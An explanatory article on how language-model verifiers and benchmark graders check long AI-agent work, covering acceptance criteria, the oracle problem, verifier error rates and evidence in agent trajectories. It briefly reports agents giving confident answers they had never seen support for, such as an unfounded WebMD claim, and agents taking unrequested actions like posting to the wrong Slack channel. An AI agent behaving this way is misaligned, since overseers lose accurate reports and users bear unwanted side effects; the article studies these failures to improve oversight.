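# Using AI models to verify the long work of AI agents, and the need for human acceptance criteria

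## What is checked, by whom and against what

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open files, run programs or use websites over many steps. Companies now give agents work that would take a skilled person hours or days, such as repairing a fault in a large program, building a financial workbook or writing a research report. Researchers call such a job a long-horizon task. Agents often finish these tasks faster than people can check the results, so people have started to use language models for the checking too. A verifier is a model, or a system built around one, that decides whether an agent's work is correct.

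For example, an analyst asks an agent for a company's revenue in the 2025 financial year (FY2025), as stated in the final financial report. The folder holds a draft of that report, which gives a figure of 100 million, and the final version, which gives 120 million. The agent lists the folder, opens a file, finds the revenue line and copies the number into a short memo. The memo is the artifact, the thing the agent delivers. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. An attempt is one complete run from request to memo. A second attempt at the same job can turn out differently because a model's output is partly random.

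*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain a verification system of the same name. In its version, the agent makes three attempts at the memo. Two memos give 100 million, from the draft, and one gives the correct amount, 120 million, from the final report. All three are still wrong because they put the amount in US dollars, while the company reports in euros.

### Criterion, evidence, decision

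To catch both mistakes, a checker needs an acceptance criterion, a condition the work must meet to count as done. Here, the criterion might be that the figure and its currency match the final FY2025 report. The checker also needs evidence. The folder's version history shows which report replaced which, and the source file's metadata shows the currency. A person or system then has to decide from the evidence whether the work meets the criterion.

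Any of these can go wrong while the others are fine. If the criterion is only "the memo states FY2025 revenue", all three memos pass. A checker that has the good criterion but sees only the memos can tell that they disagree about the amount, but has no reason to doubt that the currency is dollars. A checker that has seen the euro sign may still pass the memo because it treats the currency as a formatting detail. The next sections cover criteria, then evidence, then decisions.

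Zhang and colleagues let a claim stay unresolved when the evidence does not settle it, which seems right for a folder with two reports and no version history. Many uses of a verifier require a yes or no, though, so the verifier has to pass or fail even the doubtful cases.

### Verification and validation

The criterion itself may be wrong, so its source matters. Software engineers distinguish verification from validation for this reason. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm, writing in 1984, with the usual short form: verification is the question "am I building the product right?" and validation is the question "am I building the right product?"

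Boehm's formal definitions from the same year are narrower than the slogans. In the version given in UC Irvine's course slides, *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements from the previous phase, and validation evaluates the finished software for compliance with the software requirements. Read literally, both check only against written requirements. Pezzè and Young's *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (2008) draws a more useful distinction, in which verification compares two descriptions with each other, such as a program and its specification, while validation compares a description with what people actually need.

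Suppose an agent delivers the revenue memo with "EUR 120m, final report", exactly as the analyst asked. She wanted to compare the company with a competitor, but the company sold a large division in the middle of the year, so she needed revenue without that division. The memo passes verification but fails validation, and checking it against her request would not reveal the failure.

Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that an engineer's job includes working out what the specifications should be, as well as turning them into a correct program. He described an order-processing project whose programmers did exemplary structured work from a poorly chosen starting point. The result was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual system before it. He also cited IBM figures in which the requirements of an average project changed by 25% during development. A specification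 that was right at the start can be wrong by delivery, and a longer job leaves more time for this to happen.

Pezzè and Young write that validation necessarily involves human judgment, which brings ambiguity and disagreement, but they also show how to reduce the human's share of the work. For example, a rule might require every significant term in a document to have a glossary entry. A program cannot tell which terms are significant, but if a person marks them in a special style, the program can check without error that each marked term has an entry. The person still decides which terms are significant but no longer has to look up each one. Much of the work on verifiers for agents is an attempt to divide harder checks between people and programs in the same way.

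When a criterion is written in a form that a machine can check, it may no longer mean what the person meant, and even a flawless checker can then confidently give the wrong answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. It cites a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. One benchmark is weak evidence for a general rate.

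### The oracle problem

Even a person who knows exactly what she wants may not know what the right output is. Software testers call any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) dealt with programs that have no oracle, or whose right output is too hard to work out in practice. For example, if a program is written to compute a number that nobody knows, there is no known answer to check its output against.

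*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. In 317 of them, the source is a formal specification. Another 245 derive the oracle from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. In 76 the oracle is implicit, such as the rule that a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle is available, so a person has to judge each output using unwritten expectations and knowledge of the field. Barr and colleagues call the effort this takes the human oracle cost. They also note that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically while giving the oracle much less attention.

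Agent work can involve all of these kinds of oracle. A memo that will not open fails an implicit oracle. Last year's report can serve as a derived one, since revenue that has tripled deserves a second look. Tests and proof checkers can often check code and mathematics. Most office work has no check as direct. Zhang and colleagues describe how checking a report may mean tracing claims to sources, recomputing quantities and interpreting requirements spread across several files. A verifier is an attempt to automate the last resort in Barr and colleagues' list, which is a person judging the work.

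### What length adds

The revenue job takes a handful of steps, but it becomes longer if the analyst also wants the growth rate, a three-year forecast and a recommendation. Suppose revenue in the previous year was 100 million. An agent that took its figure from the draft calculates zero growth, when the true rate is 20%, and then bases a flat forecast and a cautious recommendation on that result. Every later calculation is correct given the one before. A checker who recomputes the growth rate from the agent's own workbook also gets zero and finds no error.

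A low error rate per step can still produce a high failure rate per job. In a crude model where each of 100 dependent steps has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of a run with no such errors is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, and errors tend to cluster on the hard steps, so the figure is only illustrative.

The evidence also gets harder to find. In a trajectory of several hundred actions, the only sign of the error may be one line showing that the agent opened the draft. If the agent never opened the final report, the 120 million may not appear in the trajectory at all. A checker that reads only the trajectory will then see a careful agent that found a figure and cited its source, so it has to go back to the folder to catch the error.

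Checking also depends on what counts as the same answer. A sensible checker treats "EUR 120m" and "€0.12 billion" as the same. Two recommendations on whether to invest can differ in structure, emphasis and even conclusion and both be acceptable. Comparing such recommendations with a single reference answer would fail good work, but a criterion loose enough to accept every good report will probably accept some bad ones.

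### What checking costs people

Most of the recent evidence on the burden on people comes from software teams, where people traditionally read each other's proposed changes, called pull requests, before merging them into the shared program. This practice is called code review.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, 140 of 202 respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Of the respondents, 55% had trouble with large changes that span several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging. These are opinions, but behavioural data also suggests that AI-generated code takes more work to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations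 from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds over AI-generated code than over human-written code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites usage data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams with high AI adoption. Some of that rise could reflect bigger pull requests.

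Using an agent can create work for people other than the user. In the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical agent users said agents lowered their mental load, and 31% said agents raised it. But 55% of the 299 people who answered a separate question said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, for an average of 1.6 hours a week. A survey that covers only people's own time savings misses those hours.

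*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) studies online discussion among developers. Practitioners in the study expect that people who have more code than they can review will review it superficially or give up reviewing. One wrote that a team in this position must either add an automated first pass or accept that human review "becomes performative".

Having a second model review each change before the merge is already common, but it is less clear whether this reduces people's workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined 24 interviews with a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company, and found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The teams under the most pressure may be the ones that adopt AI review, which would hide a real benefit. It is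 also possible that AI review saves little work because people have to double-check it. How much it saves depends on how often it is wrong.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can pass work that fails the criteria, which is a false acceptance, or fail work that meets them, which is a false rejection. Kaner calls these errors the miss and the false alarm in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Counting either error requires the right answer for each case, known as the ground truth. Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that is always right, and add that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. In practice, evaluators use labels from human experts or a benchmark's official scoring, and those labels contain errors too.

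Take 100 revenue memos, of which 90 meet the criteria and 10 do not, and a verifier that decides as follows.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memo meets the criteria | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Memo fails the criteria | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The verifier accepts 4 of the 10 bad memos, a false acceptance rate of 40%, and rejects 9 of the 90 good ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. It is right in 87 cases out of 100, fewer than the 90 that a verifier would get right by accepting every memo.

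Balanced accuracy removes this distortion. It averages the share of good work that the verifier accepts (81 of 90, or 90%) and the share of bad work that it rejects (6 of 10, or 60%), which gives 75% here. The verifier that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck in another way. The verifier agrees with the ground truth in 0.87 of cases. If it assigned its 85 acceptances and 15 rejections at random, the two would be expected to agree on "good" in 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of cases and on "bad" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, or 0.78 in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.41. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that accepts everything.

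The analyst can't tell from these numbers alone how many of the memos she receives will be wrong, because that also depends on how good the agent is. Of the 85 memos that the verifier accepted, 4 are wrong, just under 5%. Of the 15 that it rejected, 9 were fine, so a person who rereads the rejections will spend most of that time on false alarms. Pezzè and Young warn that people cope badly with long lists of mostly false alarms. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checked 100 memos from a weaker agent that got half of them wrong, it would accept 45 good memos and 20 bad ones, so 31% of what reached the analyst would be wrong. Balanced accuracy would still be 75%, and kappa would rise to 0.50.

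## How people state what counts as done

The ground truth for a verifier often comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an official scoring method called the grader. The grader applies acceptance criteria, which come in four main forms.

| Form | Who writes it | What it takes in | What it gives out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executable tests | Programmers | The delivered program | Pass or fail for each test |
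| Final-state checker | Programmers, or a model | The application's data after the agent stops | Pass or fail for each condition |
| Rubric | Experts in the field | The artifact, sometimes with a log of changed files | A mark for each criterion, then a score or a verdict |
| Blind comparison | Experts set the task and supply a human version; other experts judge | Two or more unlabelled artifacts | A preference or a tie |

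### Executable tests

An executable test runs the delivered program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the analyst asks an agent to repair a function that calculates revenue growth. One test supplies revenues of 100 million and 120 million and passes if the function returns 20%. Another supplies zero for the earlier year and passes if the function returns an error message instead of crashing. A programmer has to write each test, but running it takes almost no computing time, so the same tests can check thousands of attempts.

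To write a test, the programmer needs to know the expected output in advance, which is the oracle problem again. Her tests also cover only the cases she thinks of. A function that returned 20% for any two non-zero revenues would pass both tests. Some of what she wants, such as code that the next programmer can follow, has no expected output. A test can also be wrong and reject correct work.

Running an agent's code helps people check it even when nobody can state the exact output. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and to submit, with their code, a script that produces each paper's results. The evaluators ran the script on a fresh machine, so they could tell results the code computed from numbers the agent had typed in. They also released a cheaper variant that skips the run and marks only whether the code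 looks right. It cut grading costs by about 85%, but the scores of one OpenAI model, o1, on the two versions correlated only weakly (a coefficient of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship).

### Programs that read the final state

In many office jobs, the agent changes a workbook, a photo library or a browser profile and leaves no program to run. A checker can read the changed data directly by parsing the saved file, querying the application's database or calling its API, depending on the application.

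People wrote most of the checks in earlier desktop benchmarks by hand, which limited the number of tasks. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated this work, generating 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop applications, with starting files and an average of 6.9 checks per task. In one task, the agent has to add sales commissions to a workbook, at 10% on monthly sales above 20,000, 8% on sales from 10,000 to 20,000, and 5% on sales below 10,000. The checker opens the workbook and tests, among other things, whether the new headers are bold, whether cell D2 contains an IF formula with the expected value, and whether sample rows from each tier are correct.

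Wei and colleagues then tested how well such checkers agree with people. Human annotators judged finished runs of 120 tasks, and a hard-coded checker and a model judge (a language model that marks the work) scored the same runs against the same checklist. The model judge first read the log of the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each item. It then marked the items from the screenshots at those steps, and could fetch more if it needed them. The hard-coded checker matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks (94%), and the model judge on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the hard-coded checker agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%. It is wider for whole tasks because a task has several items and one wrong mark can change the verdict.

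Wei and colleagues explain that a serious error can barely show on the screen. In one of their examples, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. With faint grid lines, a screenshot of the wrong sheet looks almost the same as a screenshot of the right one. The workbook file records the contents of each cell, so a program that reads the file can detect the error. In a terminal, the text window where people type commands, the line that reports an error may have scrolled out of view. A screenshot of the terminal also can't show that an output file is missing, which a program can check by looking for the file.

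The tasks favoured the checker, though. Wei and colleagues kept only tasks whose criteria could all be checked by code, and set aside 17 others. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a program can confirm that the boxes, labels and arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the right two boxes. A model judge that looks at the picture could well do better on such tasks. The result of 113 against 95 is good evidence for reading the state when the state contains the relevant facts.

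Much of the checkers' lead over the model judge also comes from debugging. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with those of a language model that had examined the whole run. They disagreed on at least one point in 159 tasks. The checker was wrong in 76 of these, and an automatic repair procedure fixed 68. One faulty checker, for the photo program darktable, looked for the user's tags in a database file where the program no longer kept them, so it marked four of ten criteria as failed in a run that had met all ten. On the 120 tasks with human labels, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%, which widened their lead over the model judge from about 6 percentage points to 15. A bug like the one in the darktable checker affects every run that reaches the faulty check, and a single repair fixes the problem for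 all of those runs.

The annotators judged whether runs had succeeded, but they did not choose the tasks or the criteria. Their agreement with the checkers is therefore no evidence that people would have chosen the same criteria.

A check on the final state can be too literal. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses *ThinkingBox-Bench*, a set of 516 customer-support and helpdesk tasks. A run passes only if the final database matches a stored correct version, so an agent fails if it makes the right decision but records it with a nonstandard value in some field. Failing the run is reasonable if other software depends on that field, but it is a false rejection if a person would have understood the entry.

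The final state also contains little about how the agent got there, so the same check works for agents that operate in completely different ways. Wei and colleagues used their checks on 343 tasks to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 working through the screen with the same model working through typed commands. With typed commands, the model took less than a quarter of the time but succeeded in 67.2% of tasks, compared with 73.0% through the screen.

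A check of only the final state can pass an agent that got there by a route its user would never have allowed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *OSWorld-Pro*, and also object that an agent gets zero whether it fails at the first of many dependent subgoals or the ninth. They therefore had people label which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours, or over 16 hours each.

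A model judge can do this labelling far more cheaply, but it does better on some criteria than on others. Judging the whole set with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting cost about $250. Wang and colleagues scored judges by F1, a measure that is high only if a judge finds most of the true cases and reports few false ones. The model scored 94.3 out of 100 on whether a step completed a subgoal, compared with 97.6 for a second human. It scored 61.9 on whether the subgoal was feasible, compared with 91.6 for the human. Two people working independently also agreed less often about feasibility than about completion, probably because it is hard to tell an option that nobody has found yet from one that does not exist.

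### Rubrics

People write a rubric for work such as a research report or a legal memo, because there is no stored state that settles whether the work is good. A rubric is a list or tree of acceptance criteria that a person or a model marks one at a time.

The rubrics in PaperBench are unusually detailed. Starace and colleagues wrote each one with an author of the paper to be reproduced, which took several weeks per paper from first reading to the author's approval. Each rubric is a tree that starts from the whole task, reproducing the paper's core contributions. Each contribution gets a branch, which divides into narrower requirements, such as training a particular model with the paper's settings. The division stops when an expert who knows the paper could check a requirement in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these requirements, called leaves, or about 416 per paper.

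Each leaf of the rubric gets 1 if the submission meets the requirement and 0 if not. Some leaves concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether its results match the paper's. The agent never sees the rubric and must work out what to replicate from the paper. Published papers leave out details that a replication needs, so the agent also gets a list of clarifications from the authors.

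People also give each requirement a weight for its importance relative to its siblings, whatever its difficulty. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

branch score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

The calculation repeats up the tree until it reaches a single score for the submission. In a small replication with three branches, writing the method's code might have weight 2, running the two experiments weight 1, and matching the paper's results weight 1. If the agent writes all the code correctly, runs one of the two equally weighted experiments and matches none of the results, the branches score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the submission scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625. If the people who wrote the rubric had given the code weight 1 and the results weight 2, the same work would have scored 0.375.

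A replication that matches none of the original results can still get a respectable-looking score of 0.625. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used only the leaves about matching results, since that is what replication means, but they included the others to give agents credit for progress. This makes sense for comparing agents that mostly fail, but less sense for deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

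An expert needs tens of hours to mark one submission against a tree of this size, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge. It marks each leaf separately, using the paper, the full rubric, the requirement and the ten submission files it ranked most relevant. To test the judge, the researchers marked the leaves by hand for partial replications of five papers and compared the judge's marks with their own. Some of the replications were written from scratch, and others were modified from the original authors' code. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 scored 0.84 for about $830, and random marking scored 0.49.

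These models are from early 2025, and five papers are a small test. Starace and colleagues say that their judge is less accurate than an expert, and they leave it to later work to test the judge on submissions designed to fool it. The work of writing the rubrics is harder to reduce. They found it difficult to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. The obvious thing to try is having models write the rubrics, but it is then unclear who would check them.

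### Partial credit or all or nothing

Under an all-or-nothing rule, work must meet every criterion to pass, so the replication that scored 0.625 fails. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals first spent 5 to 10 days acting out each of 33 client projects. This produced the emails, spreadsheets and reports that an agent has to work with, an average of 166 files per project. The professionals then wrote tasks that they expected to take a colleague one or two hours, with a rubric for each.

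These rubrics are much shorter than PaperBench's, with 1 to 10 criteria each and an average of 4.06. Each criterion is a short statement that is true or false of the output. Vidgen and colleagues require the output to meet every criterion because they include only things that the work must have. One example task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. If the ratio is wrong, correct intermediate steps are of little use to the client.

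The choice of rule changes how capable the agents appear. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of eight models in the January 2026 results, met 39.5% of a task's criteria on average but met all of them in only 24.0% of attempts. The first figure would be more useful to someone training an agent, because it rises with partial progress. The second is closer to what the analyst wants to know before she forwards a memo without reading it.

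The strict rule, that work must meet every criterion, needs very accurate marking. Vidgen and colleagues also use a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which receives the task, the output, a log of changed files and one criterion at a time. They compared its marks with 747 marks by experts who had not seen the judge's. The judge passed 7 of the 535 criteria that the experts had failed and failed 4 of the 212 that they had passed, so it agreed with them 98.5% of the time. If errors are independent, a judge this accurate marks all four criteria of a task correctly 94% of the time (0.985⁴). With the 83% accuracy of PaperBench's o3-mini judge, the figure is 47%. Some wrong marks would not change the verdict, since work that fails three criteria still fails if the judge wrongly passes one of them.

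Requiring work to meet every criterion is less reliable with a long rubric, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes FrontierFinance, a benchmark with 220 investment questions and 11,543 criteria written by experts, or about 52 per question. A judge with 98.5% accuracy on each criterion would get all 52 right less than half the time. With a weighted average, random errors partly cancel out, though a consistently lenient judge still inflates every score. It therefore seems better to require every criterion when the list is short and essential, and to use an average for a long list of desirable features.

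A rubric can also let failure on one criterion override all the others. On Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of legal assignments, one serious factual error, such as a made-up citation, reduces the main score for that assignment to zero, as IBTimes UK reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This rule suits legal work because good drafting doesn't make up for citing a case that does not exist.

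All these rules depend on the criteria the experts thought to write down, and even careful experts make mistakes. Vidgen and colleagues had other professionals do 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, which revealed a minor problem with the instructions, rubric or other details in 10% of them. Rubrics also work poorly for qualities that people recognise but can't easily break into statements, such as whether a presentation would persuade a client.

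### Blind comparison by experts

An expert can often say which of two reports is better without being able to list in advance what a good report contains. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies on this ability. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product. OpenAI published the instructions and source files for 220 of the tasks, which take an expert 9.5 hours on average, with a median of 5.

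To grade a model, an expert from the same occupation receives the request, the source files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks them and explains the ranking in writing. The main result is how often the model's work beats or ties with the human's. In the 2025 study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did so in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and xAI's model, Grok, sometimes referred to itself by name.

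Grading this way takes a lot of expert time, because each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output. That adds up to 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time, per model.

The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit. Each expert could prefer the model's deliverable, prefer the human's or call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues give two experts full credit for the same verdict, half credit if only one calls a tie, and none if they have opposite preferences. Two people who tossed coins and never called a tie would average 50% on this measure, so 71% is a fairly modest level of agreement.

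Whether a memo gives the right ratio has one answer, but two competent accountants can reasonably prefer different reports. The gap between the 71% and the 98.5% from APEX-Agents is therefore not evidence that the experts in GDPval were careless. Their explanations suggest that a preference mixes several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Graders who weigh appearance and accuracy differently may disagree without either making a mistake.

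Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to imitate the experts. On the same measure, it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader's margin above chance was about three-quarters of the experts'. It agreed with the experts less often when grading work by the stronger OpenAI models. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, partly because it had no internet access and could run only one programming language. OpenAI offered the grader as an experimental service but still recommended human experts.

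Others have since replaced the experts entirely with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares agents' work with the human version on GDPval tasks, giving a model judge both versions and a rubric. Three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judged the same comparisons, and each pair of models gave exactly the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. Models can agree because they share a bias, so these figures don't show how often they would agree with experts.

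A comparison also doesn't show whether the better artifact is good enough. If the analyst asks a colleague to choose between two revenue memos, the colleague may pick the clearer one even if both have the wrong currency. GDPval partly solves this by using a human deliverable as the standard, but most new work has no finished human version to compare it with. GDPval also has clearer instructions than many real jobs. Experts rated 89% of its tasks as well specified, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that people at work often have to find out what the task is first.

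The latest version is GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI benchmark with longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score of the models tested, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points above its predecessor. People outside the company cannot repeat the comparison because the benchmark is internal. The similarly named GDPval-AA v2 is a separate project by the research company Artificial Analysis. It uses the 220 public tasks and, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, ranks models by comparing their work with each other's, with human work as a fixed point on the scale.

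## Finding the evidence in a long record of work

Whatever form the criteria take, a verifier can apply them only to the parts of the job it can access. In the revenue example, that access affects whether the verifier detects that a memo uses the draft.

| What the verifier sees | What this contains in the revenue job | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own summary | "Revenue was 100 million, according to the FY2025 report" | That the report was a draft |
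| The full trajectory | Every file the agent opened, in order | The final report, if the agent never opened it |
| Evidence extracted from the trajectory | A short list of files, figures and dates | Any detail the extraction left out, such as "draft" in a file name |
| The delivered files | The memo, and perhaps the folder it came from | Actions outside the files, such as emailing the memo to the wrong person |
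| The live environment | The folder and its version history as they are now | What the folder looked like when the agent used it |

The agent's summary is the easiest of these to read and the least reliable. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out what the medical website WebMD says about burnout. It answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. But the only page it had reached was a list of search results on loosely related topics, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the claim did not appear there.

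Nam and colleagues tested whether agents had seen the information needed to justify their answers, using 220 tasks on live websites in English and Korean. People listed the required information for each task. If the task was to find compact furniture for occasional guests, the list might include the item's dimensions and whether someone can sleep on it. The Gemini agent, the best of six, succeeded in 83.2% of tasks when judged by its answers alone. Its success rate fell to 48.6% when it also had to have seen the required information and made no claims that went beyond it. In 12.7% of tasks, it gave a successful-looking answer without having seen the required information at all.

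A model judge assigned these labels. Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini attempts in which the judge had found that a successful-looking answer lacked required supporting information, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. Some of the unsupported answers may be right, because correct answers from memory get no credit. This strict rule makes sense for prices and availability, which change after a model's training.

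### Inspecting the delivered files

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) introduced the idea of a verifier that looks for its own evidence in an agent's files. In the published version, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it on 55 tasks that each required building a small AI program. Experts wrote 365 requirements for these tasks and recorded which ones depended on others. For example, a chart of the results depends on the program loading the data correctly.

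Three coding agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted every task. Three experts first judged each requirement independently, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. They then debated until they reached a consensus, which became the ground truth.

The verifier had five parts. One mapped how the project's files depend on each other, one found the file that a requirement referred to, and one read it. Another retrieved relevant passages from the trajectory, and the last decided whether the work met the requirement. For the coding agent OpenHands, this verifier agreed with the consensus on 90.4% of requirements without using the trajectory. A direct judge, which receives a fixed record in one request and answers without tools, agreed on 60.4%.

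The direct judge agreed with the experts 60.4% of the time, which is hardly better than if it had rejected everything. The experts found that OpenHands had met 42.9% of the requirements, so a judge that failed every one would have agreed with them 57.1% of the time. The direct judge passed only 11.5%. It probably rejected a lot of good work because it never saw the files showing that the requirements were met.

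Zhuge and colleagues added the verifier's parts one at a time. The deciding part alone agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time. Adding the map raised this to 76.0%, reading files to 82.2%, and finding the right file to 90.4%. Adding the trajectory didn't help for OpenHands, though it did for the other two agents. Giving the verifier a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse because one wrong verdict led to others.

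The verifier also matched the consensus slightly more often than the average expert's first judgment, which matched it 85.7% of the time for OpenHands. The verifier cost about $31 in model fees and took two hours, while the experts took 86.5 hours, including their debates. These results probably overstate the verifier's performance a little, because the researchers chose its parts by how well they worked on the same tasks. The projects were also small, with a few hundred lines of code. The people who wrote the requirements also helped the verifier a lot, since a requirement that names a file shows where to look.

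### Testing in a live environment

Sometimes the evidence does not exist until someone creates the right situation. If a criterion says that an agent must keep its promises, a record in which it never made any cannot show whether it does. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) places the judge inside a simulated world alongside the agent. The judge might ask the agent to fetch a coffee, then check over the following turns whether it does so or only agrees to. It repeats such tests for each criterion until it has enough evidence for a verdict. The judge can talk and act only as the other characters do, and cannot edit the world directly.

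This suits a simulation better than a company's files. A verifier that sends test messages to customers, or opens and saves a workbook, may change what it is supposed to check. Live evidence also goes out of date. Nam and colleagues' judge relies on screenshots from the original attempt and never revisits the websites, because prices and pages may have changed since the agent saw them.

### Near misses in long recordings

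An agent that works through the screen may take hundreds of actions in several programs, and the one that matters can be anywhere among them. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people's work to test how well verifiers find that action. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in an important requirement, then recorded their screens as they carried out both. The recordings total 166 hours on Windows, macOS and Linux, with a median of 121 steps per recording.

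Each recording is an example of valid work when matched with its own instruction, and of invalid work when matched with the other instruction in the pair. In one invalid example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangular accent, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports the logo as instructed. Nothing in the 115 steps looks like a failure, so the verifier has to identify the shape and compare it with the instruction.

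Lù and colleagues sort the invalid examples by what went wrong. A critical mistake means the work misses its main aim, so someone has to redo it. A bad side effect means the work achieves its aim but includes an action nobody asked for, which causes cost, risk or exposure. A misunderstanding means the person misread a detail without causing outside harm, and a small edit would fix it.

The benchmark has 1,373 instruction and recording pairs, 523 valid and 850 invalid. Lù and colleagues set aside 162 for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open-weight models each gave eight verdicts on every pair, and the 528 pairs with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 formed the hard subset.

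GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's Codex tools, was the best agentic verifier on the hard subset, with a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. It accepted 71.8% of the valid work and rejected 90.0% of the invalid work. At those rates, if half the jobs were invalid, about 12% of the work it accepted would be invalid. On the easier pairs, its balanced accuracy was 92.6%.

Bad side effects were the hardest mistakes to identify. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the work and named the right kind of mistake for 77.7% of critical mistakes and 72.9% of misunderstandings, but for only 24.1% of bad side effects. It may have rejected some of the remaining 75.9% under the wrong label. A verifier that checks the work against the instruction item by item can easily overlook an action that isn't in the instruction. In one case, the recording showed that the agent had finished a project-management job but posted a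 message to the wrong Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the work, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

### Whether tools help

A survey also titled *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge given a fixed set of evidence cannot fetch what is missing before it decides. In AgentHorizon, tools for fetching evidence helped some models and hurt others, although the survey's point suggests they should help. The direct judges received every step of a recording at once, while the agentic verifiers chose which screenshots to open. These are some of the results on the hard subset.

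| Model | Tools | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
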